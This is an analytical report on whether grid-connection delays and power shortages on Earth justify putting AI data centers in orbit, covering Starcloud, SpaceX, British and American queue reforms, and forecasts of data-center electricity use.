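# Data-center constraints on Earth as the case for AI computing in orbit

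## The claim that orbit is getting easier and the ground harder

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, that carries AI chips, runs on solar power and exchanges data with the ground by radio or laser. Only small ones have flown so far, but several companies plan to launch them by the thousand. They argue that building data centers on the ground gets harder every year, because the grid cannot supply new sites quickly and many communities do not want them, while cheaper rockets and mass-produced satellites make it easier to put computers in orbit. Ezra Feilden, chief technology officer of the American startup Starcloud, made this case at the Ai4 conference in August 2026. According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, multiple developers now pitch orbit as the answer to both grid limits and local opposition.

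### What a data center needs

A data center is a building full of computers that people use over a network. To open one, a developer needs land, permission to build on it, a connection to the grid, power plants that can supply the electricity, cooling equipment, and chips. Much of the argument about orbit depends on distinguishing the grid connection from the power plants, which are easy to confuse. A new power line solves the problem if a region has spare generating capacity but can't deliver it to the site, but not if the region has too few plants.

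Engineers measure a site's demand in megawatts. A small electric heater draws about one kilowatt; a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, averaged over a year, so one megawatt covers roughly 800 homes and one gigawatt roughly 800,000, about twice as many as San Francisco has. A large AI campus draws from about 100 MW to more than 1 GW around the clock. The world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 47 GW and 1.5 percent of global electricity (O'Callaghan 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*).

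Developers now focus on time to power, the time from choosing a site to having the electricity to run the servers. According to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026), a developer can buy land, win planning permission and still have no reliable date for the electricity, and in the most constrained places the power equipment takes longer to arrive than the computers. If power comes last, faster construction or earlier chip delivery does not bring the opening date forward.

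Waiting also costs more for AI than for most industries, because the chips age fast. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Starcloud's chief executive Philip Johnston puts their useful life at five or six years. A developer who buys the chips and then waits a year for electricity loses a fifth or a sixth of what the chips could have earned. Developers may therefore rationally pay a good deal more for power that comes sooner, and the orbital companies hope to sell to them.

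### Starcloud and what it has flown

Johnston traces the company to a weekend visit to Starbase, the Texas site where SpaceX builds Starship, its very large reusable rocket. He and his co-founder first looked at an old idea, solar power stations in orbit that beam electricity down to Earth, but most of the energy is lost on the way. They reasoned that since most new power projects on Earth now serve data centers, it would be better to put the data centers in orbit, where the power is. They published a white paper in 2024 and went into business as Lumen Orbit, the name the company used until early 2025.

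Starcloud's only satellite so far, Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025. It is the size of a small fridge and carries five Nvidia processors, including an H100, a chip widely used in data centers on the ground. Fierce Network's *Space data centers* reports that within weeks Starcloud had run a version of Google's Gemini model on the H100 and trained a very small language model. This was a first, but the test was limited. Starcloud had sealed the electronics in a material that melts as it absorbs heat, and Johnston says the system cannot run continuously. A commercial satellite has to shed heat continuously, which it can do in a vacuum only by radiating it from large panels. Starcloud has tested such a radiator in vacuum chambers but has not yet flown it.

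Investors have still backed Starcloud generously. In March 2026 the company raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Benchmark, according to the Milken Institute. *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the company added $250 million to the same round in August, at more than double the March valuation. The August investors included Nvidia, which sells chips whether they run on Earth or in orbit.

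The money is for building much larger satellites quickly. Starcloud-2, which Johnston puts at around 8 kilowatts, should fly in 2027. Starcloud-3 would have 200 kilowatts and weigh about three tons. In *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*, Deutscher (2026) compares 200 kilowatts to the power used by a few dozen homes, but at the American average it is closer to 170 homes. Starcloud eventually hopes to have 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 GW, more than two-fifths of what all the world's data centers drew in 2024.

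The company's launch dates have slipped, though. Its early profile at Y Combinator, the startup program that first backed it, lists a first launch booked for May 2025 and a second for the latter half of 2026. The first satellite flew six months late, and the second has been delayed to 2027. Six months is short compared with the wait for a grid connection in a bad location, but these are single small satellites, and the plan calls for tens of thousands.

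### Johnston's version of the case

Johnston's argument is mainly about the cost of each additional data center, rather than the average cost. On Earth, he says, each addition costs more than the last because developers have already used the easy sites for energy projects. In orbit, each addition costs less because the satellites come off a production line and rockets get cheaper the more often they fly. He argues that orbit will eventually become the cheaper option, and that from then on it will make no sense to build on the ground. He expects at least half of all new computing capacity to go to space within five to ten years.

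Johnston bases this on a comparison with solar power on the ground, which he takes to be the cheapest energy available there. The costs of a solar-powered data center on Earth include land with permits, batteries and backup, and solar cells. A satellite needs no land, and in the right orbit it is in sunlight nearly all the time, so it can do without the batteries. By his count, each square meter of panel there also yields eight times as much energy as on Earth. The launch is the one large new cost. Johnston puts the break-even launch price at about $500 per kilogram and thinks rising land prices are pushing it toward $1,000.

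Johnston's figures are consistent with each other but leave little margin. A three-ton satellite with 200 kilowatts weighs 15 kilograms per kilowatt, so at $500 per kilogram the launch costs $7.5 million per megawatt. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, another interview, he says that infrastructure in orbit could cost under $5 million per megawatt, against $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States. If the $5 million excludes launch, the gap is between $7 million and $10 million, and launch at $500 per kilogram uses up most or all of it. At $1,000 per kilogram, the launch alone would cost as much as the most expensive ground facility in his range, so the higher break-even holds only if building on the ground gets much more expensive.

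The claim that costs will fall in orbit and rise on the ground is weaker than it sounds. Solar panels, batteries and gas turbines are also mass-produced, so part of the cost of building on Earth can fall for the same reason. Some orbits are also better than others, just as some sites on Earth are. The most efficient orbit for these satellites passes over the poles along the line between day and night, where the sunlight is constant, and Scientific American's *Orbital data centers could transform our night sky forever* describes it as the most sought-after one. According to Sequoia's summary of the interview, companies claim orbital positions first come, first served, and early movers are set to gain valuable ones that they can trade as space fills up. If those positions will one day sell for a good price, orbit will also become more expensive as the best ones are taken.

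### Musk, SpaceX and the prospectus

Elon Musk has made the same case to a much larger audience. At Davos in January 2026, he said that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be in space" within two years, or three at the latest (Fortune, 2026). In early February, his rocket company SpaceX took over his AI company xAI, which "added fuel to the debate" over whether orbiting data centers are feasible, according to AFP's *Launching the idea of data centers in space* (2026). In March, presenting his plans for the combined company, Musk gave electricity as the reason, saying "you're power constrained on Earth," whereas in space "it's always sunny" (Michigan Public, *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space*, 2026).

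The claim combines two arguments, and Johnston also uses both. The first is that orbit will be cheaper. The second is that developers on the ground cannot get the power at all, or cannot get it in time. A lower price would let orbit win even in a country with no shortage of electricity, while a lack of available power on the ground could let it win despite costing more. Evidence for one argument is often offered as if it settled the other, but a seven-year wait for a grid connection doesn't show whether a satellite is cheap, nor does a cheap rocket make the wait any longer.

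In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX set out a plan to test orbital data centers by 2028. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company was telling investors it hoped to do so by the end of 2027. The prospectus also warned that orbital computing may not become commercially viable. Companies selling shares have to disclose their risks, and their lawyers tend to list too many, so the warning does not show that SpaceX privately doubts the plan. But it is at odds with Musk's statement at Davos a few months earlier, which included no such reservation. Permission is no longer an obstacle, since the US government authorized SpaceX in November 2026 to launch up to a million data-center satellites, according to Ilanko (2026), in *US authorises a million satellites for data centres*.

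Almost everyone who makes this case sells launches or satellites. Starcloud wants to rent out computing on its own spacecraft. SpaceX sells launches, reportedly including Starcloud's, and is developing its own satellite, the AI1, with about the same computing capacity as Starcloud-3. It would profit from launching Starcloud's satellites and then compete with Starcloud for customers. Jeff Bezos, another advocate, owns the rocket company Blue Origin, which has also applied to launch data centers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has warned that the AI industry is "running out of electricity" and has discussed infrastructure in space as a long-term remedy. He took over the rocket maker Relativity Space in 2025.

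Google is the partial exception. It buys and builds computing on the ground at enormous scale and has no launch business. Its project, Suncatcher, is also the most cautious of these projects. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 to test whether its chips survive the radiation, and says only that space "may be the best place to scale AI compute" at some future time. The sellers may still be right, and they probably know more than anyone about what a satellite costs. But they have less reason to look hard for a site in Texas or Norway where the power could be on in two years.

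Expectations are lower outside the industry. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, an analysis by the research group Forethought, starts from the view that even a tenth of new capacity seems very unlikely to go to space in the next few years. This does not strictly contradict Johnston, whose forecast of half allows five to ten years. But if Forethought is right, companies would still have to find power on the ground for nearly all the computing they want this decade.

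### Six claims in one argument

Put as a single sentence, the case for orbit sounds like one observation about the world. It contains at least six, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Grid connections are slow.
2. Electricity itself is short, whatever the state of the wires.
3. Building power plants on site does not solve the problem.
4. Permits and local opposition add further delay.
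5. Orbit avoids all of this.
6. The time saved is worth the extra cost.

Most of the public evidence concerns slow grid connections and local opposition. This evidence is plentiful, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Even if connections are as slow as the orbital companies say and the grid is also short of power, neither problem determines when a data center opens if its developer can install gas turbines, or solar panels and batteries, next to the servers and run them within two years. The case for orbit therefore depends heavily on the claim about on-site power, which advocates seldom discuss at length.

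Delays also overlap, so adding up the worst figures for each obstacle gives a total that few real projects would face. If a site needs five years for a power connection and two years for rezoning (a local decision to change what may stand on the land), a developer who pursues both at once waits five years rather than seven, and faster rezoning would not shorten the wait. The published ranges also measure different things. Johnston's "five-to-ten-year lead time" is for permits on a new 100 MW energy project, particularly in North America. Space Daily's range of five to 15 years is for securing power for an AI data center. Space Daily says this range describes the difficult end of the market and that other projects connect faster where capacity already exists.

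Computing in orbit avoids some of the constraints on Earth, since no satellite needs a substation or a county board's vote. In its Y Combinator profile, Starcloud promised to grow "almost indefinitely without the physical or permitting constraints faced on Earth". But a satellite operator must instead deal with launch schedules, radiation, heat removal, communications and the rules for using orbits. It may also face opposition from different people, such as astronomers. Astronomers who modeled the proposed fleets found that in the most extreme case the satellites could outnumber the visible stars by a hundred to one.

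Johnston now intends his satellites for inference, the running of finished models for users, although the same early profile said orbit would let companies go on "training ever larger models". He explains that training a leading model takes a single cluster as big as the largest on Earth. Docking together even 300 MW in space is a long way off, he says, and by then the largest site on the ground may have ten times that. He expects inference to make up more than 99 percent of AI work eventually, and he may well be right. But inference suits satellites because it splits into small separate jobs, and those jobs can also run at small sites on the ground, each using whatever spare power the local grid has. The giant training campuses, for which a gigawatt in one place is hardest to find, would have to stay on Earth.

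The remaining argument for orbit is that it saves time. A single satellite can reach orbit before a large campus reaches the front of a connection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and connect them, but a fair comparison has to match capacity. By Johnston's figures, one Starship would carry 50 of the 200-kilowatt satellites, or 10 MW, so matching a 100 MW campus would take ten launches and 500 working satellites, and matching a gigawatt would take 100 launches and 5,000 satellites. He expects the first commercial payloads on Starship in mid to late 2028. Space Daily cites the property firm JLL for an average wait of more than four years for a grid connection in the main data-center markets. A developer who joined an average queue at the end of 2026 would have power around 2031, perhaps two or three years after the first commercial Starship payloads, if neither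 date slips. Orbit's lead is much longer where the wait is ten years, and there may be none where a developer can bring its own generators.

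## Why a grid connection takes years

A data center that draws 200 MW takes as much electricity from a single point on the grid as about 160,000 American homes. The nearby wires rarely have that much spare capacity, so the grid company has to work out what the new demand would overload, then order and install equipment to fix it. This takes years even when no other applicants are waiting. In the busiest places, developers also queue behind other applicants, many of whom will never build anything. Regulators can shorten the queue by changing the rules, but that doesn't speed up the delivery of transformers, so the time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from the queue rather than the equipment.

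### From application to switching on

In most of the United States, a developer applies to the local utility for a grid connection. In Britain, the biggest sites apply to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the high-voltage transmission network, and others apply to the regional company that owns the lower-voltage distribution network. The developer specifies the site, how many megawatts it needs and by when, and how quickly demand will grow as the servers arrive. Preparing an application usually takes a few weeks or months.

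Engineers then carry out a load study. They add the new demand to a computer model of the grid and look at the hours when everyone else's demand peaks. They repeat the test with each important line or transformer out of service, since the grid has to keep running if any one of them fails. The study takes from several months to more than a year. *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 review by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that grid operators designed their studies mainly for new power plants and for demand that grows gradually across a region, rather than for a single customer asking for a gigawatt.

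Utilities and developers also disagree about how to study a site that brings its own generators. According to CSIS's *What’s at Stake in FERC’s Large Load Proposal?*, developers want the study to count only the demand that the site's generators don't cover. Utilities want to count the full demand, because a generator can fail on the worst day of the year. For a campus with 200 MW of servers and 150 MW of generators, the developers' method counts 50 MW, while the utilities' method counts 200 MW and is much more likely to show that new equipment is needed.

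The study produces a list of network upgrades, with a cost and a date for each. The list may contain one new circuit breaker, or a substation and forty miles of line. Negotiating an agreement based on this list and paying a deposit takes the developer another few months. Grid companies generally won't order expensive equipment before then, because they would have to pay for it themselves if the developer withdrew.

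The items that take longest to arrive are transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty part of the network. Manufacturers build each large transformer to order, and few factories can do it. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. In 2021 it was about one year. High-voltage circuit breakers can take as long as transformers.

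Crews can prepare the site and build most of a substation while the transformer is on order, so construction may add little time after it arrives. But a new high-voltage line can easily take seven to ten years, because it crosses other people's land and needs permits along its whole route. The finished connection then needs some weeks of tests, after which a large campus usually raises its demand in stages.

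With nobody else in the queue, these steps take perhaps two years in total for a site that needs only minor work, and four or five for one that needs a new large transformer. A site that needs a new line may wait ten. These are rough estimates, and individual projects vary a lot. But JLL's average of more than four years, quoted by Space Daily, is about how long the studies and hardware would take even without a queue. Much longer waits usually mean that the site needs a new line, the queue is crowded, or both.

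### Why speculative requests clog the queue

Land with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more than land without them, and a place in the queue costs little more than the paperwork. *Curate* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, explains how this encourages speculative applications. Powered land developers collect land, permission and a connection, then sell the package to somebody who will build. They may hold a portfolio of sites and need to sell only one or a few to make a good return. Serious developers also apply for several sites, because applying is cheap and any single site may fail. As applications increase, capacity becomes scarcer, which makes a place in the queue more valuable to the next speculator.

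Suppose a substation has 400 MW to spare and five developers, A to E, apply in that order for 200 MW each. A, B and C have no customers and no money to build, while D and E have land, permits, financing and customers.

| Request | Ready to build? | Connecting in order of application | Connecting only ready projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 200 MW | No | Gets 200 MW | Gets nothing |
| B, 200 MW | No | Gets 200 MW | Gets nothing |
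| C, 200 MW | No | Waits for an upgrade | Gets nothing |
| D, 200 MW | Yes | Waits for an upgrade | Gets 200 MW |
| E, 200 MW | Yes | Waits for an upgrade | Gets 200 MW |

Under first-come rules, A and B hold all the spare power and use none of it. With requests for 1,000 MW, the planners start designing a 600 MW upgrade, though the real demand is only 400 MW, which the substation could already meet. If A gives up, its power passes to C. D gets a connection only after two of the three speculators leave, and E only after all three do. Each departure may also force the engineers to redo their study for everyone further back.

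If the grid company connects only projects that are ready, D and E get their power and nobody needs the upgrade. This helps only because the other three requests had no real projects behind them. If all five had been real, three developers would have had to wait for new equipment under any rule. The company also needs a good test of readiness. A powered-land developer has land and planning permission, so many speculators will pass a test that requires only those.

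### How long developers wait in Britain

Britain has the best public figures on this problem. The UK government's March 2026 consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, covers demand waiting to connect at the end of June 2025, when the transmission queue closed to new applications. Projects asking for 96 GW were waiting to connect to the transmission network, and another 29 GW was waiting at distribution level. The totals include factories, hydrogen plants and transport, but about 140 data centers made up some 50 GW of the transmission queue. That queue had grown by 460 percent in six months, which the government took as a sign of speculation. Space Daily mistakenly applies the 460 percent to the combined transmission and distribution queue, which roughly tripled on Ofgem's figures, from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW.

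Ofgem counted requests for 73 GW from about 315 data-center projects, including those on the distribution networks. Britain's peak demand is 45 GW. Two-thirds of the projects are for 100 MW or more, and these account for 93 percent of the requested capacity. Ofgem estimates that building all 315 would cost about £693 billion, more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. At least 9 GW of the data-center capacity in the transmission queue was originally entered as battery projects.

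Few people expect most of the queued capacity to be built. Britain has about 2 GW of data centers connected, and NESO forecasts 8.7 GW by 2036 (Anthony, GridteamAI, *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, 2026). Even if every new connection came from today's queue, only about 9 percent of the queued capacity would be running by then. The forecast may well be too low, since the Treasury wants 6 GW for AI alone by 2030 (HM Treasury, *The Data Centre Covenant*, 2026). But even three times the forecast capacity would leave most of the queue unbuilt.

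The number of gigawatts in a queue is therefore a poor guide to how long a real project waits. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) contains better evidence, from industry witnesses at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026. Matthew Evans of the trade association techUK told the committee that most operators wait three to eight years for a site. Hugh Milward of Microsoft said a planned site in the north of England could not switch on until 2033, even if the company could build it in 18 months.

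In the worst cases, the wait is much longer. Clinton Hasell of the developer Kao Data said the local network company had quoted 2037 for the next block of power at Kao Data's campus in Harlow, north of London. He also spoke of waits of up to 15 years for firm connections, which promise full power at all times. Evans knew of a site near London whose connection date had slipped by more than a decade. He called that extreme, but said dates move regularly, which makes it hard to commit hundreds of millions of pounds to a building.

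All three witnesses wanted faster connections, so they had reason to present bad examples, though Hasell volunteered that a review of the queue might bring the Harlow date forward. Developers also lose less time than the full wait, because construction can go on in the meantime. Hasell described a three-year cycle for developing a data center, so a three-year wait for power would cause no delay, an eight-year wait would delay opening by five years, and the Harlow date would delay it by about eight. Ofgem's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) notes a rise in applications to the gas network, mainly from data-center developers hoping to open before their grid connections are ready.

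### How long they wait in the United States

Utilities and regional grid operators in the United States keep separate queues and count them in different ways. Majkut and colleagues report that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years to bring a data center online. JLL's average comes from a global report and covers only places where data centers already cluster. Four to five years is therefore a fair estimate for a crowded American market, and seven is near the longest wait. Neither figure applies to developers who choose a site because its grid has spare capacity.

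By the end of 2025, large customers in Texas had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to connect more than 200 GW of demand, mostly for data centers. That was up from about 63 GW a year earlier. The highest demand ERCOT had ever served was about 85 GW. As in Britain, the total includes duplicate and speculative requests as well as real projects, so it isn't a forecast.

Applications are harder to count in PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, because developers there have applied to the local utility. A company considering three sites may approach three utilities, and each may report the project as its own. In its January 2025 forecast, PJM expected data centers to add about 30 GW to peak demand by 2030. That figure is based partly on the utilities' reports and describes expected growth, so it isn't comparable with the total for Texas.

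### Britain's fees and milestones

Britain has formally abandoned first-come rules. Under a reform that NESO is now carrying out, projects must show that they are ready before they get a confirmed connection date. Power plants and batteries must also fit the government's plan for clean power, and the two tests together have removed more than 300 GW of them from the priority list. Data centers face only the readiness test, which requires evidence on land and planning. Speculators can often pass it, as in the example above.

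Ofgem proposes to close this gap with a refundable fee. The developer of a data center of more than 40 MW would have to pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when accepting a connection offer. The developer would get the money back once the data center was switched on, but would lose it by pulling out. Each 200 MW project in the example would need between £47.5 million and £142.5 million. A developer who intends to spend about £1.9 billion on the building, at Ofgem's average cost, can probably raise that much, but someone who only hopes to sell land with a place in the queue probably can't. If all 73 GW stayed in the queue, developers would have to pay between £17 billion and £52 billion in total.

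Developers would also have to meet milestones. Ofgem wants evidence of a credible customer, orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times, and enough money and skill to finish. Projects that miss these milestones could lose their place in the queue. The milestones matter because, as Ofgem acknowledges, a developer that has put up the fee has little reason to leave unless forced out. A fee that rose over time would prompt developers to reconsider at each increase, and more respondents to an earlier consultation favored that design. Ofgem preferred the single payment because it deters newcomers more strongly and is simpler to run.

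The new rules would apply to projects already in the queue as well as new ones, and Parliament has given ministers and Ofgem the power to rewrite existing connection agreements. In late November 2026 the fee was still a proposal. Ofgem had planned to decide on it before the end of the year, and the government wants it in place before the transmission queue reopens.

The government also plans to let favored projects move ahead in the queue. NESO could reserve future capacity for them and give them capacity freed by projects that leave. This would push any genuine competing projects further back. The Data Centre Covenant, published in October, lists what a "strategic" data center must do to qualify, including making credible commitments for the capacity it requests. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* think faster connections could help projects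 go ahead, but warn that unclear conditions may complicate investment decisions.

### America's federal rules and the Texas law

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission, is trying to do something similar across most of the United States. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed it to speed up connections for large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of American demand, to justify their rules or reform them. It wanted faster studies, protection for other customers against the costs, clear rules for generators next to a data center, quick studies of those generators, and new services for customers who can cut their demand. According to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), FERC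 proposed to define a large load as a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that connects at 69 kilovolts or more.

Majkut and colleagues compared the grid operators' policies with FERC's five aims and found them plausibly good enough in only six of the 30 combinations of operator and aim. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, came closest to meeting the aims. FERC's orders did not themselves change any tariff, the document that sets an operator's terms of service (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

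The original deadline was August 17, but the orders let operators ask for a pause of up to 90 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. All six grid operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19 (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). ESIG, an association of grid engineers, similarly recommends studying requests in groups and including loads, power plants and planned lines in one study. Grouping should help because engineers don't have to start again each time an applicant leaves, and a new power plant near a data center may remove the need for an upgrade.

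The limits of FERC's authority are one reason for caution. On October 9 it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, including rules that would have let PJM cut power to large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC found that these rules intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). States regulate electricity sales to final customers, including data centers. Legal limits can therefore block a rule that would shorten the queue.

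FERC normally has 60 days to rule on filings of this kind, so the first decisions may come in January 2027. The six plans also differ from one another (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Majkut and colleagues expected the whole effort to proceed piecemeal over several years, and nothing since July suggests otherwise.

Texas moved earlier because its grid lies largely outside FERC's control. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. They must also make a financial commitment, but the law left the details to the state's utility commission. The $100,000 fee is too small to deter developers who plan to spend billions, and it is far below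 the sums Ofgem is considering. Disclosure may be more effective because it lets ERCOT identify projects that are listed more than once. The law also requires large loads that connect after 2025 to accept being cut off in an emergency before homes lose power.

### Connecting sooner by accepting brief cuts

This last requirement resembles a flexible connection, in which a customer gets power earlier or more cheaply and agrees to use less when the grid is short of power. It works because grid companies build for the worst hours of the year, and much of the system has spare capacity the rest of the time. In the Milken Institute panel discussion *AI Infrastructure at Scale*, Douglas Kimmelman of the investment firm Energy Capital Partners put those worst hours at 10 to 50 hours of extreme weather a year. When planners assume that a data center will draw full power in the worst hour, their load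 study shows an overload, and the developer waits for an upgrade. If the data center will reliably cut its use in that hour, the overload may disappear.

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American grid system could serve up to 98 GW of new large loads if those loads gave up 0.5 percent of their electricity over a year. Energy Central's *In an era of rising rates, policies to strengthen power system flexibility* also reports this figure. The average draw of all the world's data centers in 2024 was half that amount. A 0.5 percent cut is equivalent to 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, but most cuts would be partial, spread over more hours, and last about two hours each. With cuts of 0.25 percent, the estimate was 76 GW.

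Accepting some power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection looks like a very good bargain for a developer. By Johnston's figures, a year of waiting costs a fifth or a sixth of the chips' earnings, while cuts of 0.5 percent cost one two-hundredth. Batteries or backup generators could also keep some of the work running during the cuts. Kimmelman suggested that data centers accept having power about 98.9 percent of the time instead of the usual 99.999 percent. They would be without power for roughly 97 hours a year instead of five minutes, which would still cost far less than a year's delay.

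The Duke estimate is an upper limit, however, because it compares demand with the peak that each regional system already serves, without checking whether particular lines could carry the power to particular sites. A region may have several gigawatts to spare in all but a few hours while the substation next to a developer's land has no spare capacity. Flexibility can remove the wait for upgrades deeper in the network, but not the wait for the site's own transformers and switchgear.

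SPP has gone furthest in offering such a service. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* describes a design that would connect new loads in months instead of years but let the operator cut their power first in an emergency. Customers could run their own generators or batteries during the cut. Few other operators had anything comparable by July 2026, although several of the November filings deal with flexible demand. IFP, a Washington think tank, has urged FERC to use flexibility to unlock what IFP calls dormant grid capacity. The UK government is considering whether to require a minimum amount of flexibility from very large users such as data centers. It already helps selected projects look for alternatives, including connections that start small and grow as the network does.

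### Whether waits are getting longer or shorter

Waits for a firm connection in a crowded area were probably still growing in late 2026, or at best holding steady. Britain shows that a queue can shrink without anyone connecting sooner. NESO's reform has cut the country's overall queue from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). Yet the date or connection point will change for 210 of the 340 projects that had a protected connection date. The cuts have fallen mainly on power plants and batteries, so they are an imperfect guide to data centers. But the protected projects were the furthest along, so they should gain first if a shorter queue brings faster connections.

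The delay may be temporary. Reordering a national queue takes a lot of engineering time, and network companies can't offer earlier connection dates until they know which projects have left it. The main measures aimed at data centers have not taken effect in Britain, and FERC has not yet ruled on the November filings. If these changes work, developers with customers and money should get earlier dates from 2027 or 2028, and those who accept brief power cuts could get them sooner.

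Queue reform will shorten some waits more than others. A four-year wait is mostly studies, equipment orders and construction, so even a perfect queue would cut it by perhaps a year unless transformers also arrive faster. A quoted connection date of 2037 is more likely to move, because such dates are often calculated as if every project ahead in the queue will be built. The date will not move if it depends on a new power line that real customers need. Reform could therefore do the most to shorten the longest waits, which are the ones that make orbit look most attractive.

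## Whether there is enough electricity, and who pays for it

Faster connections would not help where the grid has too few power plants. A region can generate too few terawatt-hours (TWh) over the year, or have too few plants to meet demand in the few hours when supply is tightest. Advocates of orbital computing mostly cite annual output, but the evidence of an American shortage is stronger for those few hours.

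### Why American output stayed flat

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its prospectus, bases the argument on national statistics. US electricity generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, when China's grew about twice as fast. SpaceX concludes that grids are already under strain and calls the Sun "the only truly scalable solution."

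The figures are sound. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, counted about 4,120 TWh of US generation in 2008 and 4,180 TWh in 2023, growth of 0.1 percent a year. *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026) reports 4,430 TWh for 2025, up 2.8 percent from 2024. China's official consumption figures, up 6.8 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025, are also consistent with the comparison.

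But power plants generate only what customers use, so flat output doesn't mean that the country was unable to build them. EIA's *U.S. electricity consumption is rising again* (2025) attributes the flat years to demand, because more efficient equipment and the shift from manufacturing to services offset the effect of population and economic growth. Electricity use stopped rising in step with the economy in the mid-1990s, according to Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. A utility that built for growth anyway would have charged its customers for idle plants.

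Construction picked up once demand did. Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). These totals somewhat overstate the added supply, because solar panels and batteries make up 79 percent of the planned capacity and gas plants only 6.3 GW. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, and batteries only store what other plants generate. Plans also slip. In February, developers had planned to add 43 GW of solar in 2026, but EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, implies about 31 GW. EIA still expects total generation to rise by 2.6 percent in 2026, then by 1.2 percent in 2027, partly because it forecasts a milder summer.

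China does have an advantage, though the growth rate is a poor measure of it. After touring the country's AI hubs in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that people everywhere "treated energy availability as a given." That suggests China has spare capacity before the data centers arrive. American utilities had little reason to build spare capacity after nearly two decades of flat demand.

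The fast-growing data centers that SpaceX contrasts with a slow-growing grid also use only a small share of the grid's electricity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Growth of 22 percent in a year would add 42 TWh, less than half of the roughly 116 TWh by which total generation rose in 2025. But in the report's central forecast, data-center use grows by more than 90 TWh a year between 2028 and 2030, about four-fifths of the 2025 increase in generation.

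### How much data centers will use by 2030

That central forecast, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. The full range is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3 percent of US electricity. EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities, gives a similar range of 9 to 17 percent in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, 60 percent higher than its previous forecast. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast only about 430 TWh for 2030. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects 446 to 818 TWh by 2050, though for servers alone, without their cooling. The low end of that range is less than Smith and colleagues expect for 2030.

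Smith and colleagues forecast data centers' power use by multiplying expected shipments of servers and AI chips by the power each machine draws, then adding cooling and other equipment. The market researchers who supply the shipment forecasts keep changing them. They have cut the number of AI chips they expect companies to ship in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts, because they now expect fewer but more powerful chips. EPRI instead counts the data centers that are operating, under construction or announced in each state, but developers never build some of the projects they announce.

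How heavily the chips will be used is even less certain. The central case assumes that servers running finished AI models will be 20 percent utilized in 2030 and draw 20 percent of their full power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent increases the forecast to 782 TWh with the same number of chips. Replacing chips after four years instead of five lowers the central forecast to 590 TWh, and shipping 15 percent fewer chips lowers it to 578 TWh.

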